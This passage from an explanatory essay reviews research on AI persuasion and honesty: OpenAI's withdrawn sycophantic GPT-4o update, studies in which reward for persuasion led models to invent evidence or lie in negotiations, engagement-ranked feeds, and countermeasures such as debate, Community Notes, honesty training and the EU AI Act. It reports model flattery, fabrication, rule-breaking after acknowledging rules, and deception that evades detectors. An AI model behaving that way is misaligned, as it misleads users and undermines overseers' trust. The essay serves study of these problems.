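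In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after release. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Automatic tests had looked good, and users in a trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the measurable results were positive.

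Here, measurable approval clearly outweighed a judgement that people couldn't easily put into words. The correction came quickly because users recognised the exaggerated praise and shared examples in public. A model that flattered them a little less might have stayed in use.

### Competing for an audience

A company can learn what persuades people from its sales, even without a rating button. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had models write pairs of sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts based on real products, candidates and news articles. Twenty simulated people with different personalities chose between the two versions, and training favoured the winner. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful. The table gives the results for one of two training methods, in which the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

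| What the researchers checked for | Model | Contests won against the untrained version | Messages flagged before | Messages flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Misrepresentation in sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Disinformation in elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
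| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Disinformation on social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False content became more common in five of the six cases. In one post, the model raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80, although its source article gave the correct number. But most of the increases were small in absolute terms, and dishonesty did not always go with success. In sales, Qwen's misrepresentations increased by about 40 per cent, although it won almost no extra customers. The paper's abstract makes the connection look closer than it was, because the 4.9-point gain in votes and the 22 per cent rise in election disinformation come from different models.

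El and Zou also showed Llama's pitches to real people, who preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons. This confirms that the training made the pitches more attractive, but it doesn't show whether people were responding to the false claims.

Models can become much less honest under stronger pressure to persuade. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models to act as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, which made invented claims easy to identify. The reward depended on how far another model, acting as a juror, moved towards a guilty verdict.

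The most stubborn juror started out 10 per cent confident of guilt. Before training, the larger of the two main models raised that confidence by 37 percentage points on average, and after training by 86. Invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. Logical arguments also tended to go with larger changes in belief, so the models could have succeeded partly by reasoning better, but the reward didn't distinguish sound arguments from false ones. The trained models also became worse at recognising their own inventions, so some of the false claims may not have been deliberate, though they had the same effect on the juror.

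Other experiments give mixed results on how much lying helps. In the negotiations that *PieArena* (2026) analysed, telling one more lie per message than the other side was associated with getting about 3 percentage points more of the money at stake. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that deception emerged among bargaining agents without any special reward for it. But bidding agents in *Evolving Deception* (2026) lied at a higher rate when they had permission to deceive and did not win more often. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), 50 steps of reinforcement learning produced no clear change in deception. Wei and colleagues trained for 100 steps or more, so the difference may partly reflect how hard each group optimised.

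Software can also mislead people by what it shows them, without writing anything. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 Twitter users and compared the first ten posts that the site's algorithm would have shown each person with the ten most recent posts from accounts that person followed. The algorithm ranked posts by predicted engagement, such as likes, replies and time spent reading.

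The posts Twitter's algorithm picked expressed more anger, by almost half a standard deviation, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by about a quarter of one. Readers felt worse about those opponents afterwards. They also didn't prefer the political posts the algorithm picked, even though Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with this kind of ranking. When Milli and colleagues ranked posts by what users said they wanted to see, they found less anger and hostility, but possibly more posts that agreed with what readers already thought.

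The study measured reactions to single posts, which may not add up to a lasting change. Before the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues switched some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. The users spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers found no significant effect on how polarised they were. An algorithm can therefore make a debate more hostile without necessarily changing what people believe.

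### Persuading real people

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues carried out the largest test of AI persuasion so far in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025). Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political questions with one of 19 language models. Extra training made a model up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27 per cent. Tailoring the message to the individual made much less difference. The models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with facts and evidence, but methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In the most persuasive version, about 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate.

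This is weaker evidence that persuasion drives out truth than it looks, because when the researchers told models to use false information, the models became less accurate but no more persuasive. The errors may have been a side effect of producing so many claims in a short time. If so, a campaign could give up the false claims without losing many votes.

In a second paper, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI did better than champion debaters and collected donations almost three times as effectively as professional canvassers. That needn't involve manipulation, but if people can't tell a sound argument from an unsound one, the side with the better system may win whether or not its argument is sound. Ngo's case allowed for AI systems that were good at emotional manipulation but couldn't out-argue people in general, and these results make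 it harder to dismiss AI persuasion as merely emotional.

Most of these experiments lasted a few minutes. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues studied ordinary use in a paper that Anthropic published in January 2026. They used software to check about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that a conversation might distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. For example, the model might confirm a user's belief that someone is persecuting him, or write a message that the user sends to a partner word for word.

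Only about one conversation in 1,300 carried a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, and about one in 6,000 carried a severe risk of distorting their actions. Among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk were rated higher than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, and some of these users said they regretted it. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave good ratings.

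A company that trained on these ratings would therefore be warned about actions that people regret, but rewarded for false beliefs that people never discover. The researchers couldn't see what happened to users after a conversation ended, and they relied on another model to judge the risk, so their results don't show how often anyone came to harm. But the results suggest that real users include people like the vulnerable minority in the experiment by Williams and colleagues.

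### What works in favour of honesty

AI can also persuade people to give up false beliefs. In an experiment published in 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. After three rounds of conversation with a model that answered those reasons with evidence, their belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

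In a later study, released in January 2026, Costello and colleagues found that a model could strengthen belief in a conspiracy theory about as effectively as it could weaken it. When they told the model to use only accurate information, it became much less effective at strengthening the belief, and so was better at weakening it.

A contest between two sides can provide a similar advantage. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had pairs of language models argue for opposite answers to questions about a story. The judges couldn't read the story, but software marked which of the debaters' quotations really came from it. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent when they had no help. Language-model judges did better when the researchers selected the debaters for persuasiveness. Persuasive debaters therefore helped these judges, as long as an equally capable opponent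 could answer and neither side could invent a quotation undetected. However, each question had a correct answer. Councillors arguing about how much a client's company is worth would have no passage to quote.

Social media users also correct one another. On X, formerly Twitter, volunteers write Community Notes that add context to misleading posts. The site publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues studied about 40,000 posts and reported in 2025 that once a note appeared, people shared the post about 46 per cent less than they otherwise would have. Most of the sharing had happened by then, so the reduction over a post's whole life was only about 12 per cent. Another research team judged 97.5 per cent of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be completely accurate.

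The system relies on agreement between opposing groups, which makes it difficult for one side to abuse but also means that a correct note may never appear. Notes work best on a definite false claim, such as a photograph attributed to the wrong war. A post that gives the city's true punctuality figures but omits the length of visits might attract a note, though someone would first have to notice the omission.

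Developers can train for honesty directly. After withdrawing its GPT-4o update, OpenAI began to measure flattery and penalise it in training. In August 2025 it reported that GPT-5 was flattering in about 5 per cent of test cases, down from 14.5 per cent for GPT-4o. In early measurements of real use, flattery had fallen by about 70 per cent. These are the company's own figures, and users can't easily check them, but they show that a developer can considerably reduce a fault once it measures it. Training for honesty also reduced lying in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*.

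The models acting as prosecutors were harder to reform. Wei and colleagues first told them which methods were unacceptable, but the models sometimes acknowledged the rules in their reasoning and then broke them. Training taught them to recognise invented evidence almost perfectly, but they still used about as many unacceptable methods in court. Penalising those methods directly cut their use by more than half. However, the penalised models became only about a quarter more persuasive than at the start, whereas unrestricted training had more than doubled the larger model's persuasiveness.

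Combining the penalty with examples of honest persuasion from a stronger model gave the best results. The larger model then used 60 per cent fewer unacceptable methods and still became 49 per cent more persuasive. Coercive language, such as pressing the juror to change its mind, fell more than distortion of the facts. The models were small and another model played the juror, so the exact trade-off may differ with people.

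Detection has also had mixed results. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, an ordinary AI judge could identify the deception. Wen and colleagues tried a more sophisticated method based on a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, but it did no better than chance on the models Wen and colleagues studied. Ngo's comparison with spam filters may therefore be right for crude deception but too optimistic for subtler kinds.

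Governments have begun to ban some of the worst forms, as Ngo expected. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It also prohibits exploiting people's age, disability or poverty in this way. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban can apply even if the company never intended harm, which matters when trial and error has produced the technique.

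The requirement of significant harm leaves a gap, though, because a message that makes 2,000 clients slightly more content with short visits may not harm any one of them enough to break the law. US consumer law forbids deceptive sales practices, as El and Zou note, but it doesn't cover most political claims. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and said that free speech protection has no general exception for false statements. A broad ban on false political claims would probably fail for similar reasons, and many people would not trust a government to enforce one.

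### Whether honesty can be protected on its own

A society could try to keep debate honest without first fixing all its other proxies. It might let AI systems run factories on crude targets but forbid training a system on the reactions of the people it talks to. That would remove the direct reward that taught the prosecutors to invent evidence. But a company could still buy fifty honestly trained sales assistants, measure each one's sales and keep the most successful. If a misleading assistant sold the most, the company's own selection would favour it.

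The strength of this pressure depends on how much of a disadvantage honesty is. If false claims add little persuasive power, as Hackenburg's experiment suggests, honest companies and candidates could survive even with imperfect enforcement. The disadvantage for the prosecutors was much larger. Even a small advantage can matter in an election, where 2 per cent of the vote often decides who governs. A candidate who expects the other side to use every effective method has the same problem as the police chief who would like to give up her software, so a rule would have to bind both candidates.

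Enforcement also needs a measure of honesty, and that measure will be incomplete. If a regulator counts false statements, companies will have a reason to replace them with true but selective ones, much as the booking model stopped lying and started discouraging travel. The regulator can test messages on small random groups, tell some of them how the sender chose the message, and compare the results. That would catch some selective truths, but it is slow and works only on messages the regulator thinks to test.

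Protecting public debate should work fairly well for claims that people can compare with a record, such as what a product is made of, whether a booking went through or how many crimes the police failed to record. It will be much weaker for claims about goals that are hard to measure. If the city announces that its clients are leading better lives, people have no record to check the claim against, and nobody can penalise the city for a false statement until somebody finds out whether the claim is true.
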